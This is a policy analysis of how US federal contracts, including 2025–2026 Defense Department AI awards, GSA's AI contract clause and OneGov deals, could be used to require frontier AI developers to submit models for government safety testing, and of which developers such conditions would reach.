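None of the published descriptions of the awards includes a duty to let the government test a model. The CDAO's announcement doesn't mention government testing, and neither do the notices, which list the money as "research, development, test and evaluation" funds, the name of a budget category. Anthropic mentioned "rigorous safety testing" as one of its own commitments. Its plan to exchange performance data with the department comes closest to government testing, but it concerns how prototypes perform in use. The published descriptions are short, and the agreements themselves may contain more.

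Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, argued in an article on the institute's site that these awards badly needed independent assessment because they were for national security work. According to the same article, research and experimental contracts do not always require testing or risk assessments. If so, the department may have been following normal practice for a prototype.

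However, Khlaaf was asking for something different from a testing condition. Military test and evaluation checks whether a system does its job reliably where the military will use it, while CAISI looks for dangerous abilities in the model itself.

In mid-2023 the department set up Task Force Lima, which spent almost 18 months assessing the reliability and value of generative AI. In December 2024, about six months before the first of the 2025 awards, the task force approved the use of generative AI in general, with technical guardrails and procedural precautions.

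### The January 2026 order on lawful use

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a memo setting out a strategy for making the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

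A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a developer's models. Under "any lawful use" language, the military may use the models for anything the law allows, and the developer cannot add its own limits. In June 2025, OpenAI required every use to comply with its policies, which is the kind of term Hegseth wanted to remove.

The order's literal wording may not cover the 2025 awards, because Hegseth wrote of contracts through which the department procures services, and an other transaction agreement is not a procurement contract. In practice, the department applied the policy broadly. In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the D.C. Circuit later backed the department's removal of the company from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC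 Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

OpenAI announced a new agreement with the department at the end of that week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system around its models, according to Fortune (2026). A developer may therefore accept broad terms on how its model is used and still keep some technical control over how the model behaves. How much control OpenAI kept depends on contract language that Fortune's report does not give.

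Hegseth's order does not mention testing for dangerous abilities, and several of its instructions would make a testing condition harder to add. Hegseth wanted the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The department could still meet that schedule if the government had tested a model before release, as CAISI can under its agreements, but testing that began only when the department ordered the model would use up some of the 30 days.

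Hegseth also listed test and evaluation, along with certification and contracting, among the areas where officials had to eliminate "blockers". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board could presumably waive a testing requirement based only on department policy, but not one set by Congress. Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which here means models that do not fully behave as their users intend.

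The department does not appear to have published a standard clause on lawful use, but it has published model language on another part of Trump's AI policy. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders templates for applying the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", which require the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that following the principles is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to its own purchase and level of risk.

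The templates list the documents vendors must supply to show that a model complies. The guidance acknowledges that what a vendor can provide depends on its place in the supply chain, and that vendors closest to the original developer usually have the most information. The department would face the same problem if it asked a reseller or a platform company for evidence of safety testing.

### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

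On 1 May 2026 the department announced new deals to put AI on its classified networks. It named seven companies that morning and added Oracle a few hours later. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists all eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

OpenAI and Google already had awards from 2025. SpaceX in effect had one too, because Elon Musk had merged xAI into it in February 2026. The other five companies were new to the group. Anthropic was not included, although Claude had been on the classified networks before any of its rivals' models.

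Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the department had learned not to rely on a single partner. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), he describes the new suppliers as a mix of proprietary model companies, open-source model companies, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Working with open-source suppliers was new for the department, and the government could test their public models without any contract term. A cloud provider, like the resellers on GSA's Schedule, may have no right to give testers access to another company's unreleased model.

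The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The department may use the companies' products on both for "lawful operational use", so the public description of the deals reflects the principle in Hegseth's January order. Oracle used similar words in its announcement. Toh and Mullins conclude that the deals appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models in military operations.

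Much less is public about these agreements than about the 2025 awards, for which the department published the legal form, the agreement number and the amount committed. In May it did not say what it was paying, if anything, or when the models would be available on the networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still working out the details. The department could then have asked the companies still negotiating for a testing term without reopening a signed contract, but it mentioned no such term in its announcement.

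In October 2026, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Defense Department had found an adequate substitute for Anthropic's models. They cited news reports that the military was using OpenAI's models more widely but was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. They also argued that the department has limited ability to oversee the models it uses because it mostly rents access to them, and that the government should rebuild its own technical expertise.

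### When the 2025 awards end

OpenAI's agreement ends on 15 June 2027 and the other three on 14 July. Anthropic's has probably ended early in practice, since Fortune reported the "apparent cancellation" of the company's Pentagon contracts in February 2026. The department can let the others lapse, extend them as it has already done with OpenAI's, or move a successful prototype into production.

If the department lets the 2025 awards lapse, the companies would lose little committed money, and it could keep using their models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have the newer classified-network agreements, GenAI.mil is a separate platform, and the department could also buy some products, including OpenAI's, on GSA's terms. Any testing term the department had added to the 2025 awards would expire with them unless it wrote the same term into those other deals.

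An extension would keep the flexibility of a prototype agreement. The department would have to negotiate with the company, so it could ask for government testing in return for more time or some of the roughly $198 million left under each ceiling.

A production award would probably involve the most money, and the department could make it without competition. It might use an other transaction agreement again, and testing would again depend on what the two sides negotiated. If it chose an ordinary contract, as the Navy did with Booz Allen, the standard procurement clauses would apply, including any testing clause the government had added by the summer of 2027.

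## How a testing condition could be written into these agreements

The government does not yet appear to have a standard clause that makes developers open their models to federal testers before release. According to Tillipman, Congress could get the same result by passing a statute, the executive branch by changing its purchasing rules, or individual agencies by favouring tested models when they choose suppliers. GSA used purchasing rules to introduce its new AI clause, which became mandatory for new GSA contracts in October 2026. The clause is closer to a testing condition than anything in the published terms of the 2025 deals.

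### A statute, a rule or an agency's own choice

Tillipman would model a statute on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress regulated only federal purchasing, but other large buyers began asking for the compliance documents that vendors had to produce for federal business. Vendors then found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep separate federal and commercial versions.

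A testing statute might not spread as easily as an accessibility requirement. A vendor can check its own product against a public accessibility standard, but the threshold for a covered frontier model under Trump's June order is classified. Still, a statute would be harder to reverse than an order or a rule, and Congress could write it to include the Defense Department's prototype agreements, which the ordinary purchasing rules don't cover.

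The executive branch can add a testing condition without Congress. Typically the president issues an order and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into a memo to agencies. Officials then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation or an agency's own supplement to it. An agency that doesn't want to wait for a formal amendment can issue a class deviation, which lets its staff depart from the existing rules for a class of contracts.

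Writing a new policy into federal contracts can take from months to more than a decade. A 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information eventually led to a cybersecurity certification that the Pentagon can now require of defense contractors, but industry narrowed the scheme and slowed it for years. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" reached contracts much faster. OMB followed it with a memo on the Unbiased AI Principles, and by mid-2026 the Department of Energy was writing those principles into contracts.

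An agency can also act alone, without a new rule. It can make participation in government testing a factor in scoring bids, and a contracting officer can weigh participation when deciding whether a company is "responsible", meaning fit to receive a contract. Outsiders would struggle to track these terms because they would be spread across thousands of separate solicitations and contracts.

### Minimum requirements and scoring advantages

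An agency that prefers tested models can make testing a minimum requirement (a "floor," in Tillipman's terms) or a scoring advantage (a "discriminator"). Suppose an agency scores bids for a chatbot out of 100 points. A minimum requirement would rule out any bid built on an untested model, regardless of price or quality. If testing were worth ten points instead, that bid could still win by scoring more than ten points higher than every tested rival on everything else.

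Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often stronger at first than a minimum requirement, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate, and an agency can later turn it into a minimum. That argument depends on competition between suppliers. In 2025 GSA made OneGov deals with several rival developers at once, so extra points for testing would not have affected which of them got deals. The points could matter when an agency chooses between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its own staff, but all three developers already have testing agreements with CAISI, so none would gain an advantage over the others. Only a minimum requirement would change much for these companies, since they could lose government business if they stopped cooperating. A scoring advantage would mostly hurt developers that have no agreement.

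Whichever option an agency chose, it would need someone to tell it whether a model had been tested and how it did. Purchasing staff generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to judge a model's cyber abilities themselves. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluation for USAi, GSA's central platform where agencies try out and adopt AI models. Tillipman cites the memorandum as evidence that the government has begun to formalise its reliance on central evaluation.

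The memorandum is between two government offices, so it puts no duty on developers. It presumably concerns models that developers have already offered to agencies. But it connects GSA, which runs the Schedule, with CAISI, which tests frontier models, and GSA could enforce a testing condition without building its own testing staff. Suppliers and the public might not see the results. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government implemented the executive order, although testing continued.

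### How GSA's AI clause changed between March and October

GSA started with a much broader text than it ended with. In March 2026 it published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to insert in all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) that the wording could also cover AI a contractor used in its own work.

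The March draft would have barred foreign AI systems and components and made the main contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI. It would have let the government run unannounced automated tests on the system at any time, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. It also would have prohibited suppliers from letting their AI refuse government requests because of the suppliers' own discretionary policies. Hegseth had ordered something similar for military contracts two months earlier.

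GSA had planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through a "refresh", a periodic update to the Schedule's standard terms. Industry objected, and GSA moved the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April. The clause was also missing from the next refresh, issued on 4 June, according to *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026) by the consultancy Federal Schedules.

On 17 June GSA published a rewritten version in the Federal Register as a proposed rule. It now covered contracts in which a large language model would process government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA replaced the catch-all "service provider" with four defined roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and wrote a supplementary clause for each (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding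 Requirements*). GSA would have to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). GSA also dropped a provision that would have made AI systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". The privacy group EPIC (2026) welcomed that change but objected that the government could still use its own benchmarks to judge models against undefined principles.

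The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed GSA's authority to write one for the whole government. Nvidia complained that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data. Palantir's objection would apply more strongly to a testing condition, since a platform company also cannot hand over another developer's unreleased models.

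GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation on 28 September instead of waiting for a formal rule. It did so by adding the clause to RGO-2026-01, the memo that collects changes to its acquisition rules. Under the general instructions in the memo's July version (GSA, 2026), contracting officers may use new language immediately and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date, which for the AI clause was 19 October. They have discretion over contracts already in force and may change one only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means giving the other side something of value in return. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule after public comment, so GSA could withdraw the AI clause without rulemaking.

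### The terms nearest to testing

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can use its own benchmarks. It runs them on the product in the form its employees use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces this requires (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). "Safety" and "other factors" are probably broad enough to include test questions about cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

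The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. Will's account of the final text includes no such limit.

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes a model's outputs significantly more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or makes it less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the evaluation found. Agencies may therefore already be using the altered model when they receive the notice.

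Another term comes closer to advance access. Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the retirement, as would usually be the case for a reseller, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

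The clause falls short as a pre-release testing condition because it does not require a developer to show the government a model before releasing it to the public. The 30-day period is for an agency to check whether a successor model works for its purposes, and the developer may have released that model months earlier. The clause also covers only what the government has bought, so a developer could avoid testing of its strongest model by not selling it to federal agencies.

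The government would also be testing the wrong version for some purposes. Under the GSA clause it tests the product with its safeguards on, whereas CAISI often receives models without their full safeguards. If an agency's chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, that shows the safeguard worked in that test, but it is little evidence of what the model might output for someone who got around the safeguard.

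The clause sets no pass mark for dangerous abilities, and the sanctions for a bad result affect only the government's own use. If an assessment found that a model could help someone attack the power grid, agencies could stop using it the same day, but everyone else could keep using it. The financial penalties are also modest. GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. That is $250,000 on a $1 million order and, if the cap is based on the price, about 12 cents on a $0.47 order for Gemini.

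The assessment criteria bother some of the clause's critics more than the penalties. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that contractors should get requirements they can understand. The "other factors" have the same problem, since a supplier cannot prepare for an unstated standard. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers who knew them could train a model to do well on them. Tillipman accepts that reason for secret questions but not for a secret standard, and GSA could have published the kinds of ability it intends to test without revealing the questions.

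### Which purchases and companies the clause reaches

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, this includes chatbots, agents and office software with AI built in. The clause is automatically deleted from a contract when only the contractor uses the model, on its internal systems. It would therefore normally not cover a consulting firm that drafts a report for GSA with Claude, but it would cover a firm that builds a Claude-based assistant for GSA's staff. A contracting officer can extend the clause to internal tools in a particular contract.

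GSA abandoned the four roles in the June draft and made flowdown, the passing of contract requirements to suppliers, depend on whether a supplier handles government data. Under the final definition, a subcontractor is a company that supplies the main contractor or another subcontractor and handles government data in connection with the contract. The main contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model processing that data. It must also make best efforts to vet them and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

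When an agency buys ChatGPT through Carahsoft, the agency's prompts go to a service that OpenAI runs, so the clause should reach OpenAI. If an integrator instead downloads an open-weight model from Nvidia and runs it on the integrator's own servers, Nvidia never sees the prompts, so the clause does not reach Nvidia, although it built the model. Nvidia had asked for this result when its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

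Andrews' principle makes sense for a clause meant mainly to protect data, but not for a testing condition. A model's ability to find software flaws comes from how its developer trained it, and is the same whether prompts go to the developer's servers or an integrator's. If GSA added testing to this clause and left the flowdown rule alone, the duty would apply to a developer that hosts its own model but not to one that has someone else run it.

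The clause also treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish. Anyone can inspect the architecture, parameters, code and datasets of a fully open model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters but not its training code and data. Contractors need not pass the clause's terms on foreign origin, ownership and control down to fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI has assessed, is open-weight, so the exception would not apply to a contractor that built a federal product on it.

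The exception would limit the government's testing very little, since the government can download a fully open model and examine it without permission. The White House framework reportedly leaves out open models, so an agency that wanted one condition for both open and closed models would do better to start from GSA's definitions than from the "covered frontier model" label.

### The Energy Department's version of flowdown

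The Department of Energy's 2026 clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", is stricter. In an acquisition letter, the department told contracting officers to insert it in applicable solicitations and contracts, and warned that a contractor that failed to comply could lose the contract. Main contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors at all tiers, according to Tillipman, who mentions no exemption for companies that do not handle government data.

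If an integrator builds a document search tool for the department and hires a software firm to do part of the work, the clause applies to both companies and to any subcontractor the software firm hires. Because the department treats compliance as "material" to payment, a supplier's breach adds to the main contractor's risk under the False Claims Act, so each company has a reason to get a written assurance from any subcontractor it hires.

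An assurance may be enough for political neutrality, since a supplier can make one about a product it already sells, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. A developer that sells the software firm ordinary commercial access might refuse the term, and the firm would then have to find another model or leave the project. Flowing the condition down to every tier could therefore keep untested models out of federal work without getting them tested. That might satisfy an agency that only wanted to protect itself, but it would not help the government learn what the next model can do.

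### Defense agreements need their own term

GSA's memo applies to GSA's own contracting offices. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clause is meant for the contracts GSA runs for the whole government, such as the Schedule. A defense office that orders an AI product from the Schedule will presumably get the clause too. For contracts it signs itself, the Defense Department has its own supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation and issues its own deviations. One of these, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), directs contracting officers to use revised rules on information and supply chain security. The department would have to issue a testing clause for its own contracts in the same way, whatever GSA did.

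Even then, the clause would not cover the 2025 awards, which are outside the standard rulebooks, so the department would have to negotiate a testing term with each company. It could simply require each company to keep its existing CAISI agreement in force for the length of the award. A company that stopped cooperating with CAISI would then also breach its defense agreement.

A fuller term would have to specify what GSA's clause leaves open, including which models the company must submit, how long before release it must submit them, and what the department may do about a worrying result. Four separate negotiations could also produce four different terms, and the company with the strictest term would have reason to ask for what the other companies got at its next extension.

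The president has also given the department a way to act against a developer for its conduct generally. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump issued within days of the June order, directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A developer whose model the military uses through Palantir's platform could therefore lose that work even if it had no agreement with the department.

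This gives NSPM-11 a wider reach than GSA's clause, which applies to one purchase at a time. But the provision concerns ending contracts, and Tillipman does not describe it as requiring tests. To make it a testing condition, the president would have to make cooperation with testing one of the memorandum's policies. A company could then lose its defense work for refusing to submit a model that the department had never tried to buy. The words "where lawful" would still leave room to dispute whether the department could end a particular agreement for that reason.

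### Live contracts, renewals and new awards

The government could add a testing condition to a contract already in force, to a renewal or to a new award. It needs the company's agreement in all three cases, but what the company loses by refusing differs.

GSA periodically changes live Schedule contracts through a mass modification, which imposes the same new terms on every Schedule contractor, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts (2025). Contractors have to accept the new terms. Under GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023), those that didn't accept within 90 days could lose access to GSA's online tools or have their contracts cancelled. GSA planned to allow 60 days for the March 2026 draft of the AI clause.

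GSA scheduled Refresh 34, which was to add the final AI clause to the Schedule, for 6 November. If it kept to that date and allowed the usual 60 to 90 days, contractors would have to accept the new terms by a date between early January and early February 2027. The company under pressure would often be a reseller. Carahsoft sells many technology products through its Schedule contract, so refusing would put far more than its AI sales at risk. It would probably accept and then have to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to comply. Orders for their products are a small part of what Carahsoft stands to lose, so it has a strong reason to drop a developer that will not cooperate.

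GSA can also remove one product without ending the whole contract. Under changes GSA announced in July in *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), contracting officers can remove specific products, decline to extend a contract or end it when a contractor cannot reduce a risk that GSA has identified, including cybersecurity risks. The notice does not mention AI testing, but GSA could treat a bad test result as such a risk and take a single model off the Schedule.

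The Defense Department could add a testing term to its procurement contracts before using the next option, which is a natural time for changes, or at the next scheduled administrative modification. In its 2026 deviation, it told contracting officers to remove certain old requirements from existing contracts on that timetable, although a contractor would agree more readily to removing requirements than to adding a testing term.

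GSA has used renewals, when the two sides are already negotiating, to add AI terms without waiting for a rule. OpenAI's agreement of 10 September included GSA's AI terms and conditions 18 days before GSA issued the final clause. Wilkinson reported Anthropic's new agreement on 27 October, eight days after the clause became mandatory for new contracts. Both developers now have terms that last until around the end of Trump's presidency, so GSA would have to offer them something, or threaten something, to add testing before then.

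A testing condition is easiest to add to a new award, because the government can put it in the solicitation and a company that dislikes it need not bid. GSA's AI clause took almost seven months to go from first draft to agreed text, and contracting officers had to use it three weeks later. A testing condition would probably take longer to draft, because GSA would have to settle with CAISI, and perhaps the NSA, who does the testing and what counts as a failure. GSA could then have it in new contracts within a month.

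## Which developers a condition would cover

A clause in every new federal AI contract would bind only developers that sell to the government, directly or through someone else. The table shows which of 12 major developers have federal deals and which have agreed to let CAISI test their models. The 2026 defense column covers only the classified-network agreements that the Defense Department announced on 1 May. "None known" means that an unannounced deal may still exist.

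| Developer | OneGov deal | 2025 defense award | 2026 defense agreement | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025, new terms September 2026 | June 2025 | May 2026 | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | August 2025, new terms October 2026 | July 2025, apparently cancelled February 2026 | Left out, May 2026 | August 2024 |
| Google | August 2025 | July 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | September 2025 | July 2025 | May 2026, as SpaceX | May 2026 |
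| Microsoft | September 2025 | None | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Amazon | August 2025 | None | May 2026 | None by May 2026, unknown since |
| Meta | September 2025, for Llama only | None | None known | None by June 2026, unknown since |
| Nvidia | None known | None | May 2026 | None by May 2026, unknown since |
| Mistral | None known | None | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | None known | None | None known | None known |
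| Moonshot | None known | None | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | None known | None | None known | None known |

### The overlap with voluntary testing

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to CAISI testing about a year before they signed with GSA or the Defense Department, so those deals cannot be the reason they agreed. Google and xAI signed with CAISI several months after their federal deals. The prospect of more government work may have helped persuade them, but the dates alone can't show that.

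A condition on the 2025 nominal-price deals and defense awards would therefore add no developers to the five that already have testing agreements. Extending it to every company in OneGov would add Amazon. Extending it to the classified-network agreements as well would add Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models and is not in the table. Together, the two extensions would raise the total from five of the table's 12 developers to seven.

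Meta would be the eighth developer, but its OneGov deal gives the government little leverage. GSA's 2025 arrangement covered Llama, Meta's family of open models. Anyone can download Llama for free, so GSA did not negotiate a price, and the government has no payment to withhold. Meta has also changed its strategy since then. Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, is a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), and the Llama arrangement gives the government no rights to it.

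*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signers of another voluntary scheme, the September 2026 White House accord on internal controls and audits, as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta and Nvidia signed without having announced testing agreements. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the companies agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, nor Amazon signed it.

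The accord at first had no penalties or timetable. In December the signers agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired by the company it audits is a weaker check than a government tester, but the accord is the only one of the voluntary schemes that Meta is known to have joined.

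### What would change for companies already in testing

As far as the published terms show, the five companies with CAISI agreements could stop cooperating and keep every federal contract. If GSA and the Defense Department both adopted a testing condition and xAI then stopped giving CAISI its models, xAI would risk losing its OneGov offer for Grok, its 2025 defense award and the classified-network agreement that SpaceX signed.

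That would matter more if the companies' other reasons for cooperating weakened. Within days of Trump's June 2026 order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman attributes this partly to timing. The framework's terms did not exist yet, so companies that took part could help write them. Accepting a voluntary system was also the best argument against a compulsory one. Officials finished the framework in August, so the first reason is already much weaker. The second would also disappear if Congress stopped considering a law.

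A developer might also lose confidence in the testers. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company in a dispute with the administration might not want to give the centre an unreleased model. Today it can refuse without breaching a federal sales contract. Under a testing condition, it would have to hand over the model or give up the contracts, so the condition would put the most pressure on the companies with the most reason to be cautious.

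A condition could also guarantee access to later models. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements does not commit a company to submit every model. A developer could submit its flagship and hold back a smaller model trained to find software flaws. A contract could require the developer to submit each new frontier model while the contract lasts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current OneGov terms run for more than two years, long enough for several new models to come out.

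### Developers outside the contracts

Meta is the clearest American example. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report citing four people. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) called Meta the only major US developer without a formal CAISI agreement and described its talks with the Commerce Department as tense. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia was among the five companies with agreements, so Kuo apparently did not count them as major developers.

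The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Meta had already declined. Officials could press it to take part, but no federal deal in the table covered Muse Spark, so they had no contract to make conditional on testing.

Meta is close enough to the frontier for its absence to matter. In July it reported that Muse Spark 1.1 beat Google's then-latest Gemini model on coding and reasoning benchmarks, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, though both companies have since released newer models.

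The government has one way to act on a developer that does not participate. Tillipman points out that the June order does not require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request before designating a covered frontier model. The director could therefore designate Muse Spark without Meta's consent. But the designation would not give the government access to Meta's unreleased models, and government testers would be limited to the version that Meta offers to everyone.

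None of the table's four foreign developers (France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba) has a known federal deal. The Chinese companies are unlikely to get one soon, since GSA's new clause includes terms on foreign origin, ownership and control. Without contracts, a testing condition would not reach these developers, although American companies and consumers can use their models freely.

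Open-weight models raise a separate problem, because an agency can download one and run it on its own servers without buying anything from its maker. Amazon released such a model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If the condition applied only to products that agencies buy, it would not cover a downloaded copy of Ergo, even though Amazon has both a OneGov deal and a defense agreement.

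If the condition applied to the developer, Amazon would have to submit Ergo's successor for testing or risk its other federal business. That would not work for Mistral, which has no known federal business to lose. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), so an agency could run that model in the same way.

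The government can test any open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but only after release. By then anyone may have a copy, and the developer cannot take the copies back. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, its developer can still add safeguards on its own servers or withdraw the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, but a condition based on purchases would be less likely to secure it for them.

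### How much of the frontier the contracts miss

Capability rankings suggest that the contracts cover nearly all of the most capable developers. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). All three developers have OneGov deals and CAISI agreements.

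Which contract contains the condition matters more than how many companies that contract covers. A condition in the classified-network agreements alone would reach Nvidia and Amazon but not Anthropic, the developer of one of the two top-ranked models. A condition in OneGov would reach the developers of all three.

A general ranking is only a rough guide to danger. It covers only models that testers can use, so it omits any stronger model that a developer keeps for its own staff. It also combines many abilities into one score, so a model in tenth place could be better than the leader at a particular task, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power station.

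### Rules based on size

Legislators have mostly defined the companies they want to regulate by size, so a developer that is large enough is covered whether or not it sells to the government. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

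New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Developers with revenue above that figure must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state law requires developers to give unreleased models to government testers.

California's revenue test counts all of a company's revenue. Meta could therefore pass it on advertising sales even if Muse Spark earned nothing, and would be covered if one of its models also crossed the computing threshold. Alibaba could pass it on online retail sales.

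The federal FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July 2026, relies more on spending. It keeps California's 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models and adds two higher tiers of developers, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

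The two approaches can give opposite results for the same company. A laboratory that has trained a model above the computing threshold, earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would not be one under SB 53, because it earned far less than $500 million in any one year. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

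The federal sponsors probably chose the better measure for this purpose, because a developer can train a dangerous model years before it has many customers. A discussion draft from earlier in 2026 had used $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A large developer under the bill would have to publish a safety framework, register with a new Commerce Department official and pay for an annual independent audit. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess its safety measures continuously, with access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. This requirement is the closest thing in the bill to a testing condition. It would apply whether or not the developer had a federal contract, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

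### Whom each approach catches

Meta is the most important developer that a size rule would cover and a contract condition probably would not. A size rule would also cover a laboratory that sells only to businesses, and one that spends heavily but has not yet sold anything.

Foreign developers could fall under a size rule too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any entity, American or not, "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. Moonshot and Alibaba could qualify if they trained models above the threshold and did enough business. Enforcing the law against them would be much harder, because a court would struggle to collect a daily fine from a company with few assets in the United States.

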